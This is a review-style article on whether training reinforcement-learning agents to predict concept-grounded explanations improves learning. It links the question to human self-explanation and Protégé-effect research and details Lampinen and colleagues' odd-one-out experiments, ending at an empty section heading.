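# Whether training agents to produce explanations improves what they learn

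## What it means to train an agent on explanations

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, and learns through training to act better. The usual training signal, such as a score at the end of a game or a record of what an expert did, gives little information. Some researchers also train agents on sentences explaining why an action was right or wrong, such as "correct because it is the only striped one", phrased in concepts that people chose beforehand. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, based the idea loosely on the Protégé effect, the finding that people learn better when they teach, or expect to teach, someone else. Experiments are needed to tell whether agents benefit similarly, and their results are hard to compare because researchers add the explanations at different points in the training process.

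### Agents, policies and losses

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement. At each step, the agent receives information about the current situation, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, and the reward signal as what defines the agent's goal. Training aims to maximize total reward over time, so an action that lowers the immediate reward can still be the right one. Other agents, including many robots, learn by imitation. They receive no reward, and training pushes their actions towards those in an expert's demonstrations.

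The policy is nearly always a neural network, which computes its output through many steps of arithmetic using adjustable numbers called parameters. The early layers turn raw input, such as the pixels of a camera image, into a set of internal features called the representation. A small final part, the head, turns the representation into an action. If the representation contains no information about texture, the action cannot depend on it. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training signal, and training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

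Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* that a network trained on reward alone learns to represent only the features that predict reward, so it may learn very little when rewards are rare. Explanations might help it learn the features it misses.

### What counts as an explanation

A concept here is a human-understandable feature, fixed beforehand, that bears on the task. Das and colleagues set three conditions for a concept and illustrate them with chess. First, it must come from human knowledge of the domain, such as "capturing a queen". This excludes "higher Q-value", which means a rise in the agent's own estimate of future reward. Second, it must relate to the goal, so "king safety" qualifies but "Knight in A4" does not. Third, it must apply across many situations, as "checkmate" does, which excludes a full listing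 of the board.

A concept-grounded explanation uses such concepts to link a situation and an action to the task. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, define an explanation as text indicating "a relationship between a situation, the agent's behavior, and abstract task structure". In their example, an agent has just switched on an oven. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" explains the action. "The oven is silver" is also true, but it doesn't explain the action unless the oven's colour matters to the task.

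*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) offers a sharper test of whether a concept is idle. A concept is relevant to a decision if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions. By that test, "silver" is idle in the kitchen because the agent should do the same thing with a white oven.

The border between explanation and description is still vague, as Lampinen and colleagues admit. They count plain descriptions of an object as explanations if the descriptions name only properties that matter to the task. The text in the experiments of Nasir and colleagues is less clearly explanatory. It gives the agent's position and heading, the goal, the current subgoal, what the agent is carrying, and the last action with a verdict on whether it brought the agent closer. Only the verdict evaluates an action. Results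 from that agent are therefore evidence about the value of predicting task-relevant text, and only indirectly about the value of explaining.

### Four places for one sentence

In a simplified version of the odd-one-out tasks that Lampinen and colleagues built, a room contains four objects: a red striped circle, a red plain square, a blue plain circle and a blue plain square. Each colour and each shape appears twice, so only the striped circle has a unique feature. The agent earns 1 point for touching it and 0 for touching anything else. The task is harder than it looks because an agent that has seen only the first three objects has three candidates: the only striped object so far, the only square and the only blue object. It cannot tell from a reward of 0 which comparison was wrong.

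The setup now also includes a program that has access to everything in the room. When the agent touches the striped circle, the program writes "correct because it is the only striped one". When the agent touches the red square, the program writes "incorrect because other objects are red, plain or square". These explanations can enter training in four places.

An explanation can be a target that the network learns to predict during training. The network gets a second head that, after each choice, predicts the explanation word by word from the same representation that feeds the policy. Predicting "only striped" correctly requires features for texture and for comparison across objects, which the policy also needs. The policy never receives the explanation, and nobody has to supply one after training. Researchers call such a prediction an auxiliary output, and the correct sentence is the explanation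 target.

An explanation can be an input, given to the network along with the picture. An explanation that arrives after a choice can help only with later choices, while one that arrives before it may reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, raise this worry about language tasks, where explanations that people write freely tend to reveal the correct label. An apparent improvement in the model may then come from human labelling. Someone also has to keep providing explanations after training, or the agent has to find or generate its own.

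The explanation can be a bottleneck. The network first answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about the room ("is the object on the left striped?", "does another object share its texture?"), and the policy chooses an action from the answers alone. Raman and colleagues write the action as π_c(g_c(s)), where g_c turns the state s into a list of concept values and π_c turns that list into an action. If the network mistakes stripes for plain paint, a person can correct that answer in the list, and the action may change accordingly. However, the policy can't use anything missing from the list, so if the list omits texture, the agent can't learn to solve this room. Some designs therefore give the policy a little information beyond the concepts.

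The sentence can also trigger a reward. Das and colleagues first train a separate model on matched pairs of situations and explanations. This model then retrieves the sentence that best fits what the agent has just done, and if the sentence names a concept, the agent gets a bonus on top of the task's own reward. The policy network itself neither reads nor writes any text. In the room, the model might retrieve "moves closer to the only striped one" after a step towards the striped circle, and the agent would get 0.1 points. In the board game Connect Four, one of their two test domains, the agent gets a bonus for blocking an opponent's win but not for a neutral move. This is a form of reward shaping, which the survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes as R′ = R + F, where R is the task's reward and F is an extra term that carries outside knowledge.

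Embodied chain-of-thought, a robotics method, uses explanations in two of these places. A robot policy learns to write text about its plan, the objects around it and its next movement, so the text is a training target. The policy then takes that text as an input when it produces the action. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the method experimentally.

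### The combined loss

When the sentence is a target, training minimises a sum:

L = L_task + λ·L_explanation

L_task is the ordinary loss from reward or demonstrations. L_explanation measures how poorly the second head predicts the correct sentence. For each word in that sentence, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the head gave to the word. If the head gives "striped" a probability of 0.25, the loss for that word is about 1.39; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Researchers used this kind of weighted sum before it was applied to explanations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained game-playing agents this way, with extra tasks that involved no language, such as predicting the next reward or learning to change regions of the screen.

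The weight λ sets how much the sentences count in training. At zero, they have no effect. At a very high value, the network mostly learns to produce good sentences rather than to do the task. Lampinen and colleagues chose λ so that the two losses were roughly the same size early in training, which gave 0.033 for the basic odd-one-out tasks and 0.2 for harder ones in which the agent has to run small experiments. Nasir and colleagues used 1.0. These values can't be compared directly across the two studies, because Lampinen and colleagues add up the loss over all the words of a sentence, while Nasir and colleagues average it over 90 word positions.

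Training on this sum changes the shared layers in response to both terms, but changes the policy head in response to L_task only. While the agent is acting, no connection runs from the explanation output to the action, so explanations can affect actions only by changing the shared representation during training. For example, in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) train an image classifier to predict verbal descriptions as well as classes, then discard the language component at test time.

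Nothing forces the policy head to use the features that the explanation head relies on, so the agent's actions may depend even less on its explanations than the wiring alone implies. An agent in the four-object room could correctly produce "only striped" and still walk to the nearest red thing. Something similar happens in language tasks. Hase and Bansal review several studies in which models learned to write coherent explanations but got no better at the task, a result they call "surprising and possibly concerning".

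A recent experiment removes L_task entirely. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, let a small language model attempt programming tasks, had it write an account of each attempt in light of the feedback, and trained it only on the words of that account. Their setting is looser than the others because the model writes its own explanations in no fixed vocabulary and nobody filters them for quality. Training on the accounts can still change how the model acts, since the same network writes the accounts and chooses the actions.

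### Three senses of "learns better"

Training on explanations may help an agent learn faster, so that it reaches a given score after less practice. It may also raise the agent's final score, once learning has levelled off, or help the agent generalise better to conditions absent from its training. An agent can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others, so a claim that explanations help is hard to assess without knowing which one the experiment measured.

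Faster learning and a higher final score are different gains, but they are easy to confuse. Jaderberg and colleagues measured both on a set of three-dimensional maze tasks. Their agent learned about ten times faster than the version without extra tasks, and it reached 87 per cent of expert human performance, compared with 54 per cent for that version. Other experiments use the area under the learning curve, which rises with either kind of gain. Nasir and colleagues report it alongside their final scores. Every experiment stops at some point, so an agent that scores poorly at the end may only have been slow. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks could perhaps be learned without explanations, given enough data.

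Generalisation has to be tested separately from training performance. Suppose that in every training room the striped object is also the only red one and the only circle. An agent that chooses by colour and one that chooses by texture will both get perfect training scores. Researchers can tell which rule an agent learned only by testing it in a new room where the only striped object and the only red object are not the same object.

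The programming experiment shows the three senses diverging. Light and colleagues compared their method, training on explanations, with GRPO, a standard way of training language models on reward. GRPO's reward on the training tasks kept rising, but its solve rate on 500 tasks outside the training set fell from 48.0 per cent after 40 updates to 46.0 after 90. Training on explanations levelled off at around 20 updates, when the model solved 49.2 per cent of the same 500 tasks, up from 44.2 before training. Its lead of 1.2 points over GRPO's 40-update score is only six tasks, so it should not be given much weight. The difference in speed is larger. Training on explanations reached 49.0 per cent after 1.29 hours, while GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0.

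### Explaining during training and explaining afterwards

Most research on explanation in this field aims instead to make an agent's behaviour understandable to people. Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers with this aim in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The survey separates intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable by design (a set of rules, for instance), from post-hoc explanations, which researchers generate after learning is over, too late to change what the agent learned. People judge a post-hoc explanation by whether it is accurate and helps them, whereas they judge an explanation used in training by how well the agent performs.

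A bottleneck falls on the intrinsic side of that division. The extra output fits neither side well, since the agent learns it during training but the policy stays as opaque as before. The program that writes "correct because it is the only striped one" uses the contents of the room and never inspects the network, so its sentence describes the task and would be equally true of an agent that touched the striped circle by luck. A good task score does not establish whether the agent's own predicted sentence states what drives its behaviour, a property called faithfulness.

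### Where the sentence belongs

Researchers hold four competing views on where explanations should enter an agent's training. Lampinen and colleagues hold that the agent should predict explanations as an extra output, because doing so builds useful features without making the policy depend on the words. Raman and colleagues base the agent's decisions on concepts that a person can read and correct. Das and colleagues use explanations as a source of reward, arguing that a sentence naming a concept marks a step that matters for the goal. Supporters of embodied chain-of-thought want the policy to write out its reasoning before it acts, so that each action can build on the text.

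## The Protégé effect in people and what would count as one in a machine

The hope that explaining will help an agent learn rests partly on an analogy with people, which Das and colleagues draw explicitly. People learn more, on average, when they teach or explain, but several processes could produce those gains, and a neural network has no equivalent for some of them.

### Where the term comes from

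Chase, Chin and colleagues introduced the term in *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect* (2009), after two experiments with a program called Betty's Brain. A child teaches an on-screen character by drawing a map of causes and effects, with links such as "heat release decreases body temperature". The character answers questions by following the links, so a faulty map leads to wrong answers. Chase and colleagues call the character a "teachable agent", but they studied the child's learning.

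In the first experiment, 62 eighth-graders spent two lessons learning how a fever works. One group believed they were making the map to teach the character, while the other believed the character represented them and the map was for their own study. Nothing else differed on the first day, and both groups could chat online instead of working. The children who thought they were teaching spent nearly twice as long reading the passage about fever. They also changed their maps more often over the two days, an average of 12.7 times a day compared with 8.1. They did better on the harder questions of a written test, and on the hardest ones the low achievers among them matched the high achievers in the other group.

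In the second experiment, 24 fifth-graders thought aloud as they worked. After a round of a quiz game, every child in the teaching group chose to revise, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Those who revised for a character spent an average of 8.6 minutes on it, compared with 2.5 for those who revised for themselves. The teaching group did not score higher on the test, earning 0.85 points per question out of 2 against the other group's 0.95, a difference that is not statistically significant. Chase and colleagues attributed the lack of a test advantage to the short session and a text written for older children.

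Both 2009 experiments found extra effort, but only one found extra learning. *Teaching without learning*, a poster from Lund University, gives further reason for doubt, since it reports no correlation between the Protégé effect and knowledge test scores among 94 Swedish pupils. Both groups in the 2009 experiments also drew the same kind of map, so the difference between them can't come from explaining as such, and evidence that explaining helps has to come from elsewhere.

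### Explaining to oneself

In 1989 the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues reported that students who explained worked examples to themselves more often, and better, also learned more. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, points out that in such observations learning may produce the explanations instead of the other way round. An experiment Chi's group ran in 1994 bears on this. Eighth-graders read a text about blood circulation, with one group explaining each line to themselves and the other reading each line twice. The explainers learned more, but they also spent almost twice as long on the text, about an hour extra. Slow readers could also come back for another session, and spreading study over several sessions is known to help.

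Later experiments allow a better estimate. A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and four colleagues combines 69 comparisons covering 5,917 learners. Prompting learners to explain improved their scores, with a Hedges' g of 0.55 (the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups). If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner would score higher than about 71 per cent of unprompted learners.

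Two subsidiary results matter more here than the headline result. Learners who explained had an advantage of 0.67 over those who got nothing extra, and 0.35 over those who received a ready-made explanation. The second advantage counts against the "coverage hypothesis", which holds that explaining helps only because it adds content missing from the material. If that were so, reading the content should work just as well. However, only six studies made this comparison, and individual experiments disagree. In one that Bisra describes, learners did better on inference questions when they received explanations than when they wrote their own. The other result is that g was 0.41 when both groups studied for equally long, but this rests on only five studies because most didn't report each group's time.

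### Explaining to someone else

*Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that preparing to teach improved learning over ordinary study by g = 0.35, and that preparing and then teaching improved it by 0.56. Kobayashi (2024) used 39 studies to examine how the two steps interact. Teaching helped learners who had studied expecting to teach (0.48), but had almost no effect on those who hadn't expected to (−0.02). Learners who expected to teach and did so outscored those who expected to but never taught by 0.38, so expectation alone doesn't account for the gain.

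On this evidence, explaining does little for people who did not prepare for it, which complicates any attempt to carry the effect over to machines.

The benefit of teaching may also depend on the pupil. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, proposes that the level of interaction between teacher and pupil explains why the benefit varies so much between studies. Uchida, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI*, had ten university students explain English words to a language model playing a beginner. The students remembered more after three and seven days than they did with a version without the model. However, one student scored 60 per cent lower with the model and called the system "stressful", and a sample of ten is too small to settle much.

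### Why it might work

Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is Learning by Teaching Other Students Effective?*, sorts theories of the effect into five categories. The oldest theory in this literature is motivation. Chase and colleagues suggest that children feel responsible for their character, that failure hurts less when the character can take part of the blame, and that fixing the map is an obvious way to improve. Their recordings fit this. After a wrong answer, 60 per cent of the teaching group expressed some negative feeling, against 7 per cent of the others, and one child said "Whoa, I really need to teach him more".

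Koh, Lee and Lim (2018), in *The learning benefits of teaching*, offer a simpler explanation. Someone who teaches without notes has to recall the material, and recalling it strengthens memory whether or not anyone is listening. In their experiment, as described by Jarrett (2018) in *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective*, 124 students studied a text on the Doppler effect for ten minutes, then spent five minutes on one of four tasks: teaching it to a camera without notes, teaching it from a script, writing down all they could remember, or doing arithmetic. A week later, the students who had taught without notes and those who had written down what they remembered both did better than those who had taught from a script. Kobayashi (2022), in *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching*, puts these advantages at 0.57 and 0.65 standard deviations respectively,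 with no significant difference between teaching without notes and written recall.

The experiment can't separate the effect of recalling the material from that of composing an explanation, because students reading from a script do neither. All the students had also studied expecting to teach, as Jarrett notes, which may have helped the recall group. In other experiments, explaining outperformed plain recall by 0.36 to 1.10 under certain conditions. Kobayashi raises the further difficulty that explaining aloud tends to help while explaining in writing does not, yet recall seems to work equally well in both forms.

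A third account is that explaining helps because learners have to select what matters, organise it and connect it to what they already know, and may notice gaps as they do so. Students who put more of their own inferences, examples and analogies into their explanations do learn more, though this may be because able students do both. *In Their Own Words* (2023), a handbook on the science of learning, points out that for explaining to help, learners must already know enough about the subject to make sense of the material.

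Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, argue that explaining a case means fitting it under a general pattern, so people who explain look for one. They tested this with made-up categories whose members shared a broad rule. People asked to explain why items belonged to a category were more likely to find the rule than people who described the items, thought aloud or studied freely. Describing was better for learning the details of individual items. This account makes the clearest prediction about generalisation of all the accounts, because it concerns what people learn as well as how much.

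It also predicts when explaining should harm learning. *The Hazards of Explanation*, by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, reports two experiments that support this prediction, one on artifacts and one on social categories. Explaining made learning worse when the patterns had exceptions, because people held on to the broad rule and overgeneralised. The title of a related paper by the same researchers, *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, sums up the danger. If the odd one out earned the point in nine rooms out of ten, and the red square earned it in the tenth for no reason, someone explaining the nine would probably be slower to learn the tenth.

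### A test for machines

These studies suggest three requirements for a Protégé effect in a machine. The agent must generate the explanation itself, that same agent must improve, and it must improve more than it would if it got the same information another way.

Requiring the agent to generate the explanation excludes agents that only read explanations. It also excludes the reward design that Das and colleagues described with the term "protégé effect", because a separate model retrieves the explanation in that design. The extra explanation head qualifies, at least in a weak sense.

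In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made a language model lose part of its knowledge of Python programming, then trained it on a second model's explanations of its mistakes. The first model regained some of its accuracy. Nobody trained the second model, so it had no chance to learn from explaining, which makes this an example of ordinary teaching rather than the protégé effect.

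The requirement about information is the hardest to meet. In the four-object room, a reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The explanation "Correct because it is the only striped one" adds another log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits for a learner who doesn't yet know whether colour, shape or texture mattered, if all three were equally likely. An agent that trains on these explanations therefore gets more information than one that trains on reward alone, so outperforming the reward-only agent is no evidence that explaining helped. A fair comparison agent would receive the same sentence as an input after each choice, and would have the same network and amount of practice. The six studies in Bisra's meta-analysis that gave explanations to the comparison group did roughly this with people, and they found about half the advantage seen against learners who received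 no explanations.

### What carries over to gradient training

Motivation has no counterpart in these agents, because the researcher sets the number of updates and the weight λ on the sentences. Reading for twice as long would correspond to training for twice as long, but a fair experiment must keep training time equal. Strictly speaking, then, the effect that Chase and colleagues named can't occur in these agents. The agents also don't have anything like a period of study in which they expect to teach, and people who taught without one gained nothing measurable from teaching.

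The retrieval explanation also applies poorly to machines. Recalling a text can change a person's memory even if nobody checks the answer, but a network's parameters don't change when it produces a sentence. They change only when training uses a loss that compares the sentence with something.

Finding gaps in one's knowledge does have a mechanical analogue. The explanation head gives the correct word a raw score, then converts it into a probability p. The derivative of the loss −log p with respect to that score is p − 1, so its magnitude is 0.75 when p = 0.25 and 0.1 when p = 0.9. It is largest for the words the agent predicts worst. But the agent relies on the target to reveal the gap, and it can't go back and reread the passage it misunderstood.

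Building links carries over to machines in part, because the policy can use features that the network develops to produce the explanation. But an agent that starts from random parameters, unlike a pretrained language model, has no earlier material to connect new material to.

The search for patterns has the closest match in the agent. The same few concepts recur in the sentences for thousands of rooms, so a feature that works across all of them is an efficient way to predict the words. Unlike a person, though, the agent doesn't have to discover the pattern, because whoever wrote the sentences has already picked it. The hazard of overlooking exceptions probably carries over too. If the sentences name a rule and leave out its exceptions, training will push the shared features towards the rule, and the policy may do worse on the exceptions.

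The largest difference is who supplies the right explanation. Bisra's meta-analysis left out studies that combined explaining with feedback, so its learners mostly relied on their own explanations, and they gained even though some of those explanations were bad. An agent with an explanation target has to be given the correct sentence, like a pupil who must reproduce the teacher's explanation and is marked on every word. Such an agent could still pass the test, and that would be useful to know, because it would mean that an agent learns more from predicting a given explanation than from reading it. But people who explain something nobody has explained to them are doing something different. The language model that Light and colleagues trained on its own accounts comes closer to that, although it received feedback on each attempt before it wrote.

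## The case for explanations as an extra output

Learning to reproduce a supplied explanation is easier than working one out, but it can determine whether an agent learns a task or only guesses. The main evidence comes from the odd-one-out experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. Their agents started from random parameters, so they knew no language, and a program supplied every correct explanation. On the harder tasks, agents that learned to predict the explanations succeeded about 90% of the time, while agents trained without them did little better than chance.

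Reinforcement learners struggle with credit assignment, the problem of working out which events in a long sequence led to the reward. Lampinen and colleagues note that explanations ease this problem for people by linking a single event to a concept that will be relevant in other situations. They propose that agents benefit because predicting explanations makes such concepts easier to learn and keeps agents from settling for easy features that only partly solve the task.

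### The agent and its loss

At each step the agent receives an image of the room. A visual encoder network condenses the image into one vector (a list of numbers). This vector and the latest reward go into a memory, a four-layer transformer that can use information from earlier steps. The memory outputs a new vector, which all of the agent's heads take as input.

The policy head picks the action. The value head estimates how much reward is still to come, which lets the training procedure judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The explanation head is a small recurrent network, an LSTM, that writes a sentence one word at a time. In the two-dimensional version of the tasks, a fourth head tries to redraw the input image. The loss for that version is

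L = L_RL + L_image + 0.033·L_explanation

L_RL covers the policy and value heads and includes a small bonus for trying varied actions. Lampinen and colleagues dropped L_image in 3D after finding that it made no substantial difference in 2D.

### The rooms and the sentences

The two-dimensional room is nine squares by nine. It holds four objects that vary in colour (19 options), shape (11), texture (6) and type of position (4, such as "in a corner"). As in the simplified version, one object has a unique feature and the other values come in pairs. The agent has 128 steps to choose an object by walking onto it.

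The program writes two types of explanation. Before the choice, whenever the agent stands next to an object, it writes a property explanation such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the choice, it writes a reward explanation. If the agent chose well, this might be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If not, it lists every feature the object shares with others, as in "Incorrect because other objects are red horizontal-striped triangles or in-the-corner". The agent only has to recognise one object to predict a property explanation, but to predict a reward explanation it also has to compare that object with the other three.

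After a choice, the agent stays in the room for up to 16 more steps and predicts the reward explanation at each one. Agents trained without explanations get the same extra steps, so both groups have equal experience of the room. Cutting the extra time to a single step slowed learning only slightly.

In three dimensions, the agent sees the room in first person, so it often has to compare an object in view with others it remembers. The objects vary in size instead of shape, and the agent chooses one by grabbing it.

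### What the agents learned

The table shows the percentage of correct choices in the last 1 per cent of training. Guessing among the four objects would score 25 per cent. The bottom two rows are for a harder version of the task, in which the agent has to run experiments.

| Task | With explanations | Without | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3 | 61.9 | 5 |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7 | 29.5 | 3 |
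| Learning to experiment, easy levels | 96.9 | 24.0 | 4 |
| Learning to experiment, hard levels | 90.5 | 24.6 | 4 |

The 61.9 in the first row is an average over four features that the agents learned unevenly. Agents without explanations quickly learned to spot a unique position and partly learned colour, but learned almost nothing about shape or texture. If each feature decided a quarter of the episodes, an agent that always solved position and colour and guessed at the rest would score 62.5, so the average is consistent with an agent that learned only the two easy features. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a rule that earns reward often enough to keep the agent from finding the right one. Agents trained with explanations learned all four features.

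In three dimensions, the agents trained without explanations barely learned, scoring 63 points lower than those trained with them. Lampinen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, separately for the two groups. The group without explanations needed a lower rate because its scores fell below chance at the higher one. Bad tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

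The more helpful type of explanation depends on the task. In two dimensions, either type was enough, though agents learned considerably faster with both. In three dimensions, property explanations alone worked about as well as both types together, while reward explanations alone did worse. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that describing an object when they encounter it trains agents to store the features they will need once it is out of sight.

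### When reward leaves the rule open

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether explanations can determine how an agent generalises. They changed the training rooms so that the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, while the other three objects matched one another. The reward therefore favoured none of the three features. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The fourth had no unique feature.

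Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55 per cent of the time, by shape 24 per cent and by texture 15 per cent. Other agents trained in the same rooms with explanations that mentioned only one feature. Agents that learned to explain by colour chose the oddly coloured object 95.5 per cent of the time. Those that explained by shape chose by shape 87.5 per cent of the time, and those that explained by texture chose by texture 86.2 per cent of the time.

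Explanations could single out shape even though the uniquely shaped object was always the uniquely coloured one as well, because a given shape did not always have the same colour. A triangle may be red in one room and green in the next, so the agent can only predict "triangle" reliably by using features for shape. The policy then relies on features that the explanation head has made prominent.

This is the clearest evidence that predicting explanations affects how agents generalise as well as how fast they learn. Agents followed whichever feature the program had named, but the test rooms have no correct answer, so the result does not show that explanations make generalisation more accurate. A person who knows that shape is what matters could use explanations to rule out a misleading correlation with colour. Someone who wrongly believed that colour mattered would presumably steer the agent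 towards that mistake just as effectively.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of labelling. The sentences in each condition included both property and reward explanations, and an extra head that only named each object's shape might have led the policy to rely on shape in the same way.

### Learning to run experiments

The most demanding tasks give the agent four trials. A single hidden feature, such as colour, determines the reward in all four, and it changes from one episode to the next. In the first three trials, the agent has a "magic wand" that can change the colour, shape or texture of one object. No object is unique at the start, so the agent has to make one unique and then choose it to see whether a reward follows. In the final trial, the wand stops working and three objects are each unique in a different feature. A correct choice there earns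 10 points, against 1 in the earlier trials, so the agent benefits from using the early trials to find out which feature determines the reward.

On the easy levels, all the objects start out alike, and the agent can transform one and then pick it. On the hard levels, the features come in pairs. If two objects are red and two are blue, turning a red one blue leaves the other red object unique, and the agent has to choose that one. Without explanations, agents stayed at chance on both kinds of level.

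The reward explanations here also name the hidden feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". Agents could not learn the hard levels from property explanations alone and needed both types to master them in the training time available. The agent never receives the explanation as input, so it can't read off the answer and still has to experiment at test time. But in training it gets direct practice at the inference the task requires, working out the hidden feature from what it did and whether a reward followed. The agent without explanations has to discover from reward alone that a hidden feature exists. The 66-point gap on the hard levels therefore measures the value of a very informative target.

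### What the controls rule out

An agent that predicts sentences gets more training signal than one that doesn't, and any extra signal might have helped. Image reconstruction tests this, because redrawing a 99-by-99-pixel image at every step provides far more signal than a short sentence. All the two-dimensional agents in the main experiment had the reconstruction loss, including those that scored 61.9. When Lampinen and colleagues removed that loss, agents with explanations still did well. The amount of signal therefore can't account for the gain. A reconstruction loss rewards the network for capturing every detail of the room equally, whereas the sentences mention only what matters for the choice.

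Predicting any structured text might also act as regularisation, a constraint on the network that improves learning whatever the text is about. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues gave some agents sentences that the program drew at random from all those possible in any room. These agents did no better than agents trained without explanations.

In another condition, the sentences fitted the current room but ignored what the agent was doing. On about 10 per cent of steps, the program picked one at random from those that could arise in that room. On the basic tasks, agents trained this way learned much more slowly but ended up at a broadly similar level. On the experimentation tasks they learned nothing, even at the easy levels. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that explanations should respond to the agent's behaviour. But the random choice also made the sentences less predictable. An agent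 can't know which of many true sentences the program will pick, so its explanation head can at best spread probability across them. Either the loss of relevance or the loss of predictability could have slowed learning.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching the properties directly. In half of the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for going to the matching object. This did not noticeably speed up learning of the odd-one-out task, even when the agent had a separate policy head for each task, so knowing what "red" looks like is evidently not enough. Predicting the sentences may work better because it makes the agent use the properties in the situations where it has to compare them.

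On easy tasks, where only position or colour could determine the reward, agents trained without explanations learned just as fast as those trained with them. When only shape or texture could determine the reward, explanations sped up learning a great deal, but agents without them still made some progress. They had made none on these two features in the full task, where they could rely on easier features. Explanations thus seem to help most when the agent would otherwise learn a shortcut.

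The agents' error in predicting sentences fell sharply early in training, well before they mastered the task. This order would be expected if the language builds features that the policy then uses, although it can't prove that on its own. Lampinen and colleagues also report that giving the agents explanations as inputs did not help.

Each condition had only two to five runs, so larger differences are more reliable. The gaps in the four main comparisons are 29 to 73 points, and the standard deviation between runs is never above 2.2, so more runs would be unlikely to overturn them. The control results are less certain. The tests of the curriculum, the easy tasks and the removal of image reconstruction had two runs per condition, and the test of irrelevant sentences had three. Several of these controls support a claim that something made no difference, which is hard to establish with so few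 runs.

### A null result from a different design

*Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations* (Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues, 2020) had earlier tested whether explanations help, and reported that its data did not confirm a benefit. The agents learned a two-player arithmetic game, Papi's Minicomputer, against an opponent that planned three moves ahead and also acted as teacher. One group received demonstrations, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A second group received explanations, which compared the opponent's move with up to three alternatives and gave the difference in reward. A third group received both, and a fourth received neither. Every agent trained on 100,000 examples in total, and Tulli and colleagues repeated each condition 100 times.

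The researchers expected agents given both explanations and demonstrations to learn fastest, but combining the two brought no improvement. This null result does not extend to every comparison. Agents with explanations alone needed the fewest examples to win most of their games, and demonstrations alone gave a slight advantage.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to help because they did not relate to the abstract structure of the task. The design points to a more basic reason. The agent was a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for the estimated value of each action a in each state s. To use an explanation, it added the reward r of the teacher's move to the stated difference, r′ − r, where r′ is the reward of the alternative. The result is r′, so the agent made the update

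Q(s, a′) ← Q(s, a′) + α[r′ + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a′)]

Here a′ is the alternative move, s′ is the state it leads to, α is the size of the update, and γ is the weight on future reward. The comparison that made the example an explanation cancels out, leaving exactly the update the agent would make after a demonstration of a′. A table also has no shared features for a sentence to shape, and the agent never produced an explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against using explanations as an output.

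### Learning from an expert instead of reward

Explanations might help a reinforcement learner simply by changing what it tries. An agent that starts to understand the wand will use it more sensibly, earn more rewards and so collect better data to learn from. Imitation learning rules this out, because every agent trains on the same demonstrations regardless of what it understands.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents on the experimentation tasks by having them copy the actions of an expert program. The researchers wrote the program to test colour, shape and texture in turn until it found the hidden feature. Some agents also learned to predict explanations, with that loss weighted at 0.1. These agents learned the task well and did equally well on combinations of features held out of training. They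 also coped with rooms where all three features had the harder, paired arrangement, although at most two did in any training room. Agents without explanations learned and generalised much less well, even though they too had the expert's actions to copy at every step. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than better exploration.

The test with confounded features gave the same pattern as before. Imitating agents that had learned to explain by shape chose the odd shape, and those that had learned to explain by texture or colour chose by those features.

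Agents did not need explanations in a simpler task, where they saw the values of five variables directly and had to discover which influenced which. They copied an expert that first changed each variable in turn and then used the results to raise a target variable. They came close to the best possible score without any explanations, even when the crucial link had never occurred in training. Since agents can learn to experiment without explanations, explanations seem to help them with extracting relations between objects from raw pixels.

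The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a text version of the wand task. They gave it four worked examples, none of which had the hidden feature used in the test. The model handled the new feature when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably when they included both. Its parameters did not change, so this result concerns explanations that a model reads and writes while solving a task, rather than explanations as a training target.

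Several researchers from the original study ran the imitation experiments with the wand, using the same environments and three runs per condition. These experiments extend the original finding to another way of training, but they aren't an independent replication.

### Other tasks, and the range where prediction helps

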